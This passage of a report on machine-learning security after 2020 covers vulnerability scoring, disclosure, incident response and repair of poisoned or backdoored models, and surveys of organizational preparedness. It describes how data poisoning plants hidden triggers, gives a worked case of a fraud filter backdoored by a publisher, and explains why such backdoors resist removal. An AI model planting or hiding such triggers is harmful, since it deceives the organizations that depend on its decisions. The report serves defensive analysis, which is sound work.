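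Suppose a bank's fraud filter has a backdoor that approves payments of exactly $41.17. One reviewer might rate the loss of integrity as high because the attacker controls the filter's decision, while another might rate it as low because the payments are small. They could also disagree about the attack's complexity, since anyone can make a payment but only someone who knows the trigger can use the backdoor. If the attacker needs no privileges or help from a victim, scores could range from 3.7 (low severity) to 7.5 (high). The severity formula also doesn't include a success rate, so an evasion attack that works 3 percent of the time is hard to distinguish from one that always works.

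### Does a model's weakness deserve a CVE?

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that weaknesses in AI models usually shouldn't get CVE identifiers. Identifiers exist to track separate weaknesses that someone can fix, whereas almost any model is open to evasion, theft and privacy attacks if outsiders can query it freely. Giving each model an identifier for these attacks would only repeat what is already known. NVIDIA compares a model to a database. When attackers steal data through a badly written website, the flaw is in the website, not the database.

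This comparison is only partly convincing. A programmer can close the hole completely by fixing the website, but if an application developer limits queries to a model or filters its inputs, the model will still make the same mistakes on whatever gets through. NVIDIA also supplies models and ML software, so it has an interest in who is held responsible, although its argument would still allow CVEs for frameworks, including its own.

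CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, takes the opposite view in a note. It calls misclassification a vulnerability in the learning algorithm itself, because an attacker who can interact with a model trained with it can always fool that model. That is a fair technical description, but a single identifier for the algorithm would cover an enormous number of models, and their owners would not learn from it what to install or change.

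NVIDIA makes one exception, for a model that someone has poisoned to create a backdoor. The flaw is then in a particular file, and people need to know whether they have that file. A CVE would help them, even if the only remedy is to stop using the model.

Few CVEs concern attacks of the kind in the survey. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a system of AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVEs published from 2021 to 2025. About 1.05 percent were ordinary flaws in the software used to build or run AI, and about 0.52 percent (roughly 670) concerned adversarial attacks. The second figure could be too high, because if the system mislabeled one in 200 of the other CVEs as adversarial, it would produce about 640 false cases.

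### What the CVE program, CERT/CC and OWASP have done

The CVE program now allows identifiers for flaws in AI products, but it hasn't settled what counts as a flaw in a model. At an October 2024 workshop, the CVE Program (2024) presented new rules that no longer depended on the type of technology. Its AI working group, formed that August according to Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem*, then drafted a guide to deciding which flaws should get identifiers. The draft covers prompt injection and bugs in loading model files. According to CVE Board minutes (2025), the group emphasized that most problems arise in applications rather than in models.

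Companies still have a lot of discretion over which flaws get a CVE. OpenAI (2025) assigns CVEs for its own products but excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety rules) and other problems with a model's behavior. It also generally assigns none for flaws on its own servers. That makes sense if the purpose of a CVE is to tell customers to install a fix, because OpenAI can fix its servers itself. But a company whose data leaked through such a flaw would have no CVE number to look up.

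CERT/CC has expanded its system for handling reports. Its parent, the Software Engineering Institute, formed a team for AI security incidents in November 2023 and in 2026 connected CERT/CC's disclosure system to FLARE-AI, a service for reporting flaws in AI. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that CERT/CC and the AI incident team review the reports and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. This process can help even when a flaw never gets a CVE.

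In *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) argue that flaws in ML models need a specialized process because they differ from software vulnerabilities. FLARE-AI is a compromise that provides a separate way to report AI flaws but uses familiar arrangements for contacting the companies.

OWASP has mostly categorized risks. Its list of risks for language model applications gives analysts a common name for prompt injection, but it doesn't identify specific flaws in specific products. OWASP has also started a scoring project that adds features of AI agents, such as how independently they act, to a CVSS score. This might help with scoring agents, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement over how to score a hidden trigger.

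The people who process vulnerability reports have little time to spare. Participants at a July 2026 forum held by the CVE Program (2026) said that AI tools for finding ordinary bugs had sharply increased their workload, partly through duplicate and false reports. Reports of models' learned weaknesses would add to that workload and be even harder to verify.

### Responding to an attack

If ransomware infects a laptop, responders work out which other machines it could have reached and disconnect them. Siva Kumar and colleagues expected this kind of containment to be difficult with ML because companies build models deeply into other systems. Switching off a fraud filter, for instance, might stop every card payment. The researchers asked for a way to isolate a compromised model, much as antivirus software isolates an infected file.

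CISA's 2025 AI playbook mainly guides AI developers and users on voluntarily sharing security information with the agency and its partners. In May 2026, CISA, the NSA and agencies from four other countries released guidance on adopting AI agents carefully (CISA, 2026). Neither document is mainly a manual for a bank responding to an attack on its model.

CoSAI's framework is much closer to one. It follows the usual phases of incident response:

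1. **Preparation.** The company lists its models, their owners and their data, records how they normally behave and keeps secure backups. It also holds practice exercises every quarter.
2. **Detection and analysis.** Responders confirm that there has been an attack, classify it and identify the affected users and data.
3. **Containment.** They copy the evidence, then limit the damage. With a chatbot that has a memory, they reset the memory. With a system that looks up documents, they quarantine the suspect source. With an agent, they disable its tools.
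4. **Eradication and recovery.** They remove poisoned data or return to an earlier model, try to repeat the attack, and restore the service in stages.
5. **Review.** Within one to two weeks, they discuss what went wrong. They can also submit the case to ATLAS.

The framework also addresses the confusion over responsibility that Mink and colleagues found in their interviews. In its sample division of labor, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an ML engineer does it, and the legal team advises.

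Some of the steps are hard to carry out. For example, a company can remove poisoned data only if it knows which data is poisoned. The framework also includes no evidence that companies using it recover faster, which is understandable for such a new document but leaves its value uncertain.

Speakers at NIST's May 2026 workshop differed over how much of this is new. Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services said that companies could apply the same planning cycle to new assets and kinds of failure. Kyriakos Lambros of Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, agreed that the cycle still works but said that agents expose weaknesses in every phase. For example, cutting off part of a network may not contain an agent that has permission to act in many places, so responders have to withdraw its permissions instead. Each view suits the speaker's business, but the practical advice is similar: companies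 should know which models they have and start collecting logs before an attack.

Because it can take weeks to find out why an AI system failed, Brennen makes the more basic recommendation that every system have a plan for that period before it goes into use. For example, if an attack led a bank to turn off a filter that scores a million payments a day, the bank could have people check the riskiest 2 percent. At five minutes each, those 20,000 payments would take more than 200 people a full working day, every day, which the bank would want to know before the attack.

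NIST is still deciding what to change in its general guide to incident response. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, set out plans to update the guide for attacks on AI and to write separate recommendations for misuse and malfunction. But Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, asked which actual incidents justify new guidance, a sensible question given how few attacks on companies' own models are on record. NIST's draft cybersecurity profile for AI already recommends setting criteria for sorting and confirming AI incidents, according to Covington's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

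### Finding out what happened

After isolating an infected computer, investigators copy its disk and memory and look for the cause. Siva Kumar and colleagues didn't know what the equivalent evidence for ML should be. It might include the model file, the queries, the training data, the logs or even the hardware. They noted that a company using a cloud service couldn't collect the same evidence as one running its own model.

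CoSAI now gives a fairly complete list of what investigators should save for language models: the user's input, the company's hidden instructions to the model, the settings, the model's version, the raw output and the records of any outside tools. They need the raw output because the same input may produce a different answer next time.

Agents make it harder to replay an incident. If an agent took 30 steps and each had a 95 percent chance of repeating, the full replay would match only about 21 percent of the time (0.95³⁰). Lambros therefore recommends capturing, before any incident occurs, whatever is needed to reproduce an agent's behavior.

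These records can show what a model did, but often not why. Suppose poisoned training data has led a fraud filter to approve payments to a criminal's shop. The logs will show the approved payments, and good records will show which data went into each round of training. But thousands of past payments may have influenced the decision, and the poisoned ones can look normal. CoSAI recommends tracking which user inputs enter the training data, which narrows the search but doesn't identify the poisoned inputs. A cloud customer may not be able to search at all, because the provider holds the model and its training data.

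### Why a poisoned model can't be patched like code

A programmer can often fix a buffer overflow by adding a check on the length of the input, without disrupting the rest of the program. A poisoned model can't be fixed by correcting one line, because training adjusts all of its parameters together. Each poisoned example can affect many parameters, and each parameter also helps the model do its normal job.

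*Rollback* means returning to an earlier version of the model. It works well if the company has a version from before the attack and knows when the attack began. The company loses whatever the model has learned since then, so a fraud filter from two months ago will miss newer scams. If the bank's first version came from a poisoned download, the bank has no clean version to return to.

*Retraining* builds a new model from cleaned data. This can remove a backdoor completely, but only if the company finds enough of the poisoned documents. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, so an attacker who had inserted 2,500 would still have enough after a cleanup that caught 90 percent of them. Retraining also leaves the model open to evasion. Siva Kumar and colleagues pointed to evidence that inputs which fool one model often fool another,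 so a new model may share the old one's weaknesses.

*Unlearning* is an attempt to get the result of retraining without the cost. One approach estimates how the parameters would have turned out without the poisoned examples:

*θ*′ ≈ *θ* + *H*⁻¹ Σ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*),

where *θ* stands for the current parameters, *L*(*z*, *θ*) is the model's error on an example *z*, and the sum covers all the poisoned examples. *H* describes how the error on the clean examples curves as the parameters change. For a model with 13 billion parameters, *H* would have about 1.7 × 10²⁰ entries, so in practice engineers have to use rough approximations.

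The formula's correction may barely change a model that has learned the poisoned examples almost perfectly, because the model's error on them is nearly flat and the gradients in the sum are close to zero. The formula also requires the poisoned examples, which a company that only downloaded the model doesn't have.

A company that trains its own models can prepare for exact unlearning by splitting its data into, for example, 20 parts, training a separate model on each part and combining their predictions by vote. If one part turns out to be poisoned, the company only has to retrain one of the 20 models. But each model learns from less data, which can make the system less accurate for as long as it is in use.

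None of these methods can undo what the model has already done. Approved payments stay approved, and information that has leaked stays leaked.

### A backdoor in a downloaded model

Suppose a bank downloads a free text model and trains it further on 50,000 of its own emails to catch fraudsters who impersonate a supplier and ask the bank to change an account number. The bank doesn't know that the model's publisher had trained it to treat any message containing "per the harbor schedule" as harmless. A year later, an outside researcher discovers the trigger.

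In 2020, the researcher would probably have announced this in a paper or a blog post. The bank's security team followed CVE alerts, so it might not have heard until a data scientist read the announcement. She would then have had to find out whether the bank used that model. If nobody had kept a list, and an engineer had renamed the file, she might have spent days asking colleagues.

They would then have struggled to decide what to do, because the security team could disconnect a server but didn't know what else depended on the model, and the data scientists had never responded to an attack. They could have searched the bank's email archive for the trigger phrase to learn whether anyone had used it, but without logs they couldn't have told how the model had scored those messages. They would probably have switched the model off and built a replacement from another free download, which they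 would have had little reason to trust more.

In 2026, the researcher can report the backdoor through FLARE-AI, and CERT/CC can contact the site that hosts the model. The backdoor might get a CVE, since it could qualify for one even under NVIDIA's strict view. If the bank has followed CoSAI's advice, it has a list of its models and where they came from, and can find the affected system within minutes. Model signing wouldn't have protected the bank, because the attacker published the model.

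The incident commander orders copies of the model and its logs, then takes the model offline. Employees follow the bank's containment plan and telephone suppliers at a known number before changing any account details. Investigators search the logs for the trigger phrase and find 14 messages that the model passed as safe. The bank has used the model for twelve months but keeps these logs for only six, so it still has to search the email archive for the first six months.

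The bank can repair the model only a little better than it could have in 2020. Rolling back won't help because every version contains the backdoor, and the bank can't use the unlearning formula without the poisoned examples. It could train the model to handle the known phrase correctly, but the attacker may have planted a second phrase. If a trigger could be any five words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there would be about 3 × 10²³ possibilities, far too many to test.

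The bank therefore starts again with a model from a publisher it has better reason to trust. Before training the model on the 50,000 emails, the bank has to check their labels. If employees added messages to the training data as "safe" because the old model passed them, the new model could learn the same mistake.

Finally, the bank tests the replacement model on 300 fraudulent emails that contain the trigger. If it catches all of them, the bank can be 95 percent confident that the model would miss no more than about 1 percent of similar emails containing that trigger. The test provides almost no evidence about other triggers.

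### The twelve gaps in 2026

| Gap in 2020 | State in 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Catalog of attacks | Filled | ATLAS is public and regularly updated |
| Secure coding guidance | Partly filled | Guidance exists, but no coding rule reliably prevents prompt injection or poisoning |
| Static and dynamic analysis | Partly filled | Tools can attack a model or scan its file for code, but a scan doesn't reveal learned backdoors |
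| Logging | Partly filled | CoSAI has specified what to record, but AI systems often go unlogged |
| Detection that teams can share | Partly filled | A shared format exists, but CoSAI's samples leave out key methods |
| Automated tests before release | Partly filled | Tools exist, but there is no agreed standard for passing |
| Red teaming | Filled | It is an established practice, though it doesn't show how likely an attack is |
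| Transparency centers | Partly filled | Customers can inspect some models and check signatures, but neither proves that a model is safe |
| Tracking and scoring vulnerabilities | Partly filled | CVEs work for applications and frameworks, but fit learned weaknesses badly |
| Incident response | Partly filled | CoSAI has a detailed guide, while NIST is still planning its update |
| Forensics | Partly filled | Good logs show what a model did, but seldom which training data caused it |
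| Repair | Open | Rollback and retraining work only under favorable conditions, and no test can rule out an unknown backdoor |

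## Are more organizations prepared now?

More organizations now check AI products for security problems before using them. There is much less evidence that they defend their models against poisoning, theft or evasion, because most large surveys cover AI "tools", "practices" or "governance" rather than these defenses. A company could answer yes to all of the survey questions without ever having tested a model against an attacker.

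### From 37 to 64 percent in a year

The biggest reported improvement comes from the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, which asked whether respondents' organizations had a process "to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them". Sixty-four percent said yes, up from 37 percent a year earlier. Forty percent of all respondents reported periodic reviews and 24 percent a single check, which leaves about a third with no process.

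The World Economic Forum ran the survey from August 25 to October 1, 2025, and kept 804 of the 873 responses after checking who had sent them. The respondents came from 92 countries and included 316 chief information security officers, 105 chief executives and 123 other top executives. The rest included academics and people from civil society and the public sector.

In describing its method, the World Economic Forum doesn't explain how it recruited respondents, but it thanks 14 organizations for contributing to the survey, including the Cloud Security Alliance and ISC2, an association of security professionals. If these groups passed the questionnaire on to their members, the respondents' organizations probably take security more seriously than most.

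The 37 percent comes from the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025), which had 321 qualified respondents. If both samples were random, the margin of error on the 27-point increase would be about six points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. A change in who answered could explain part of it. Suppose that in both years 80 percent of large organizations and 20 percent of small ones had a process. To produce the whole increase, the share of large organizations in the sample would have had to rise from 28 to 73 percent. A shift that big seems unlikely, so some of the improvement is probably real.

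### Why 64 percent can't be compared with 12 percent

In the 2020 survey, three of the 25 organizations that gave usable answers (12 percent) secured their ML systems. This figure and the 64 percent measure different things, so the 52-point difference between them does not show how much preparedness has changed.

Suppose a bank is buying an assistant that summarizes customers' emails. The bank's process might be a form on which the supplier states where it stores data, whether it encrypts the data and who can log in. These are sensible things to check, and a bank that checks them can truthfully answer yes to the Forum. But the supplier's answers wouldn't reveal a backdoor in the model or prevent hidden instructions in an email from affecting the assistant.

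A check before deployment can also miss later attacks, since someone could poison the bank's fraud filter when the bank next retrains it. A bank that had trained its own filter to resist evasion might still answer no if it had no written procedure for assessing AI tools.

The respondents' jobs differed too. Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed the people in charge of building models and of securing them, while about two thirds of the Forum's respondents were top executives. Executives should know whether a policy exists, but the people who retrain the models are more likely to know whether anyone follows it.

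### What UK businesses do

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) asked a more specific question in its *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024). DSIT hired a research company, which interviewed 350 businesses by phone in January and February 2024. All of them used AI or planned to, and 50 came from each of seven industry groups. The company asked to speak to the person responsible for cybersecurity at each business.

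Of the 239 businesses already using AI, 40 percent reported using security measures "explicitly regarding the AI technology". Forty-seven percent had none, and 13 percent didn't know.

The interviewers then asked the 150 businesses that had such practices, or intended to introduce them, what the practices were. The most common response, from 29 percent, was that they didn't know. Another 27 percent mentioned firewalls for AI, 19 percent said they made sure personal data didn't go to third parties, and 7 percent mentioned logins or passwords. None of the categories DSIT published involved testing a model against attacks or checking its training data. The 40 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how many businesses could resist the attacks on Microsoft's list.

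Businesses without such practices gave reasons much like those in the academic interviews. Fourteen percent hadn't thought about it or didn't know enough, another 14 percent didn't use AI for anything sensitive, and 10 percent considered AI part of their general security. Of all 350 businesses, 39 percent didn't expect AI companies to build in any specific security features, and a third weren't sure.

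The survey reached only 3 percent of the 10,924 businesses called, though many of the others never answered or had no plans to use AI. DSIT didn't weight the results and warned that they don't represent businesses in general.

DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) has a better sample, a representative group of 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities that the polling company Ipsos questioned between August and December 2025. Thirty-one percent of the businesses used AI, were adopting it or were actively considering it. Of these, 24 percent had security practices to manage the risks of using AI, 38 percent planned to introduce some within 12 months, and 31 percent had no such plans. The figures for charities were similar.

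The drop from 40 to 24 percent doesn't show that UK businesses became less careful, because the later figure includes businesses that hadn't started using AI. Only 21 percent of all businesses had already adopted it. If every business with such practices were among them, the share of actual users with practices would be

0.24 × 31/21 ≈ 0.35,

or about 35 percent. The 2024 survey had also deliberately included extra medium and large businesses, which tend to be better protected. The two results are compatible with no change at all.

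Official figures for the European Union are less helpful. *NIS Investments 2025*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (2025), surveyed 1,080 professionals about cybersecurity spending and practices, 83 percent of them from large enterprises. The detailed results (Philippou, Komzaite-Kraujale and Skritaite, 2025) cover topics such as patching, staffing and preparedness for ransomware, but no section is devoted to securing AI systems.

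### Differences by size and sector

In DSIT's 2024 survey, 31 percent of AI users with fewer than ten employees had AI-specific practices, compared with 40 percent of all users. How a business got its AI seems to have mattered more. Of those that bought ready-made products, 31 percent had such practices, compared with 63 percent of those that paid another company to develop AI for them. But the 63 percent figure comes from 35 businesses, so even with a random sample the true share could be from about 46 to 77 percent.

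A business that commissions a model has to discuss its data and design with the developer, and can raise security then. Signing up for a chatbot requires no such discussion, and few small businesses make up for this by checking their suppliers. In DSIT's later survey, 12 percent of businesses with fewer than ten employees had formally reviewed the security risks from their immediate suppliers, compared with 48 percent of large businesses.

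Large businesses were also more than twice as likely as businesses overall to have adopted some AI, at 45 percent. Seventy-six percent of them had a formal plan for responding to security incidents, compared with 21 percent of the smallest businesses. This supports the earlier suspicion that Microsoft's sample made industry look better prepared than it was because it included many large organizations.

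DSIT reported sector differences for general security rather than for AI practices. In the 2024 survey, 64 percent of financial businesses and 65 percent of information and communication businesses had audited their systems for vulnerabilities in the past year, compared with 48 percent of businesses overall. These sectors are better placed to add model tests, but the figures don't show whether they have done so.

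### IBM's breached organizations

IBM publishes the most detailed annual figures on AI controls in its *Cost of a Data Breach* report. It also sells security products, so its figures deserve less weight than the UK government's. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, carries out the study, which includes only organizations that have had a data breach of some kind. The 2026 edition covers 602 organizations breached between March 2025 and February 2026, according to IBM (2026).

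ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026), an article in a trade publication, compares the controls that organizations reported in the last two editions.

| Control | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict approval before deploying AI | 45% | 38% |
| AI governance technology | 39% | 33% |
| AI governance framework | 39% | 33% |
| Employee training on AI risks | 36% | 30% |
| Regular audits for unapproved AI | 34% | 29% |
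| Adversarial testing or red teaming | 22% | 25% |

The last row is the closest to the 2020 survey's subject, and it's the only one that rose. But the increase is small. Two random samples of 600 organizations would differ by at least three points about a fifth of the time even if nothing had changed. Ponemon's samples aren't random, and it studies different organizations each year, so neither the rise nor the larger falls can show what any particular company did.

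The first row seems to contradict the World Economic Forum's finding that checks before deployment had become more common. However, the two surveys asked different questions, and a company can assess a tool without requiring approval to deploy it. Their samples also differ, because one includes only organizations that had been breached. Still, anyone who cites the Forum's increase as proof of better preparation should mention that a similar measure fell in another large survey.

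IBM (2025) reported that 13 percent of organizations had suffered breaches of AI models or applications. The figure rose to 21 percent in 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery. Some or all of this increase could come from better detection, because another 8 percent of organizations in 2025 didn't know whether they had suffered such a breach. If all of them had, which is an extreme assumption, the 2025 figure would already have been 21 percent.

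Most of the known causes were ordinary. Compromised connections, applications or plug-ins accounted for 27 percent of these incidents, and badly configured cloud services for another 27 percent. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that model inversion was the most expensive kind, with an average loss of $6.07 million. This is surprising because public records contain almost no real cases of it. The article doesn't say how many incidents the average covers, and some respondents may have used the term for any leak of data through an AI system.

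IBM emphasizes that 92 percent of the organizations with AI breaches lacked proper access controls for their AI. Across the whole sample, 40 percent applied access controls to AI models and data. If these questions measured the same thing, about 49 percent of organizations without an AI breach had the controls, compared with 8 percent of those with one. This gap is weaker evidence that access controls work than its size suggests, because a respondent whose AI system had just been breached would naturally describe its controls as inadequate. Access controls also do little against an authorized user who sends harmful inputs.

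### Who does the work?

None of these surveys reports how many organizations have staff dedicated to securing AI, so their results can't be compared directly with the six of 28 organizations that were ready to assign someone in 2020. The closest figure is in IBM's 2026 data, where 19 percent of organizations said their governance and security teams worked together on overseeing AI. The 2020 share was 21 percent, but the similarity is a coincidence. Two teams can work together without either employing anyone who knows how to test a model, and a company might have a specialist who has no contact with its governance team.

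Many small businesses have no specialist to assign to machine learning security. For DSIT's 2025/2026 survey, Ipsos asked to speak to the person most responsible for cybersecurity. In businesses with fewer than ten employees, only 3 percent of these people had a specific IT role, and they were much more often the owner or chief executive. The preparedness of such businesses depends largely on what their suppliers do.

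### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act is the clearest example of a law that names the attacks in the 2020 survey. Article 15 requires "high-risk" AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change how they work. The law firm Lewis Silkin explains that the defenses in these systems must address poisoning, evasion and confidentiality attacks "where appropriate". Confidentiality attacks would include the survey's two privacy attacks and probably model theft.

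Companies don't have to comply yet. The duties were due to take effect for many systems on August 2, 2026, but the EU amended the Act a few days earlier. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2, 2028 as the date for AI in products that already have to meet EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

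These duties fall mainly on the system's provider, and many systems are not covered. For example, the Act's category for credit assessment expressly excludes AI that detects financial fraud, so a bank's fraud filter would not be high-risk on that ground, although an attacker could profit greatly from poisoning it.

"Where appropriate" also gives companies a lot of discretion over which defenses they need. A draft European standard, *prEN 18282*, covers organizational and technical measures against the same attacks and could make the duty more specific. For now, the Act gives companies a reason to prepare, but it can't explain much of what the 2024 and 2025 surveys found.

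### Has exposure grown faster?

The main evidence that preparedness has improved is the large increase the World Economic Forum reported, along with organizations' plans. Thirty-eight percent of the UK businesses using or considering AI intended to introduce security practices within a year. More than half of the breached organizations in IBM's research planned to invest in AI security and governance tools, a much larger share than the year before. These plans deserve the same caution as the six organizations' willingness to assign staff in 2020.

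The evidence that exposure has grown is stronger for some industries than for others. In UK finance, the share of firms using AI rose from 58 percent in 2022 to 75 percent in 2024, according to a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Central Banking's *AI is a double-edged sword for cyber security* reports that outside suppliers provided a third of the uses, and that three suppliers accounted for 73 percent of the cloud services. An attack on one supplier could therefore affect many banks.

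Growth looks slower across UK businesses as a whole. The ONS, the UK's statistics office, found that the average number of AI technologies per business changed little between September 2023 and June 2026. But that number doesn't measure what each technology can do. A business that replaced a chatbot with an agent that reads email and changes files would still have one technology, but an attacker could gain far more by misleading it.

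Employees who use AI tools without permission add to the security risk, because a company can't assess a tool before deployment if it doesn't know about it. In IBM's data, the share of organizations with security incidents involving unapproved AI tools rose from 20 to 43 percent in a year.

Opinion surveys are weaker evidence. The World Economic Forum reports that 87 percent of respondents identified AI vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk of 2025. But the accompanying chart covers whether each risk had increased or decreased, so the 87 percent probably said only that this risk had increased, not that it was growing fastest. In NeuralTrust's *The State of AI Agent Security* (2025), 30 percent of more than 160 security leaders reported mature safeguards for AI agents. NeuralTrust sells AI security, and what counts as "mature" depends heavily on who is judging.

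Exposure and preparedness can both rise while the number of unprotected organizations also rises. If *E* is the share of organizations that use AI and *P* is the share of those users that are protected, the share that use AI without protection is

*U* = *E* × (1 − *P*).

Suppose that 12 percent of the UK financial firms using AI in 2022 were protected, the same share as in Microsoft's survey. About 51 percent of all firms would have been using AI without protection (0.58 × 0.88). With 75 percent of firms using AI, at least 32 percent of those using it would have to be protected to keep that share from rising.

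Whether the firms met that threshold depends on what counts as protection. If a process for assessing AI tools is enough, and the Forum's 64 percent applies to them, *U* falls to 27 percent. If protection means testing models against attacks, and IBM's 25 percent applies, *U* rises to about 56 percent. Neither the Forum's figure nor IBM's comes from UK finance, and the years don't match, so these values of *U* are not estimates for real banks. But the answer for industry in general also depends on which measure is used.

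An assessment process protects a company mainly against careless suppliers and ordinary break-ins, and preparedness for those risks may well have kept up with exposure. Few organizations report doing anything aimed specifically at poisoning, model theft or evasion, and exposure to those attacks has probably grown at least as fast as protection against them. The 25 percent figure is a strict measure of preparedness, however, because it leaves out companies that have never tested a model but limit how many queries each customer can send or keep outsiders away from their training data.
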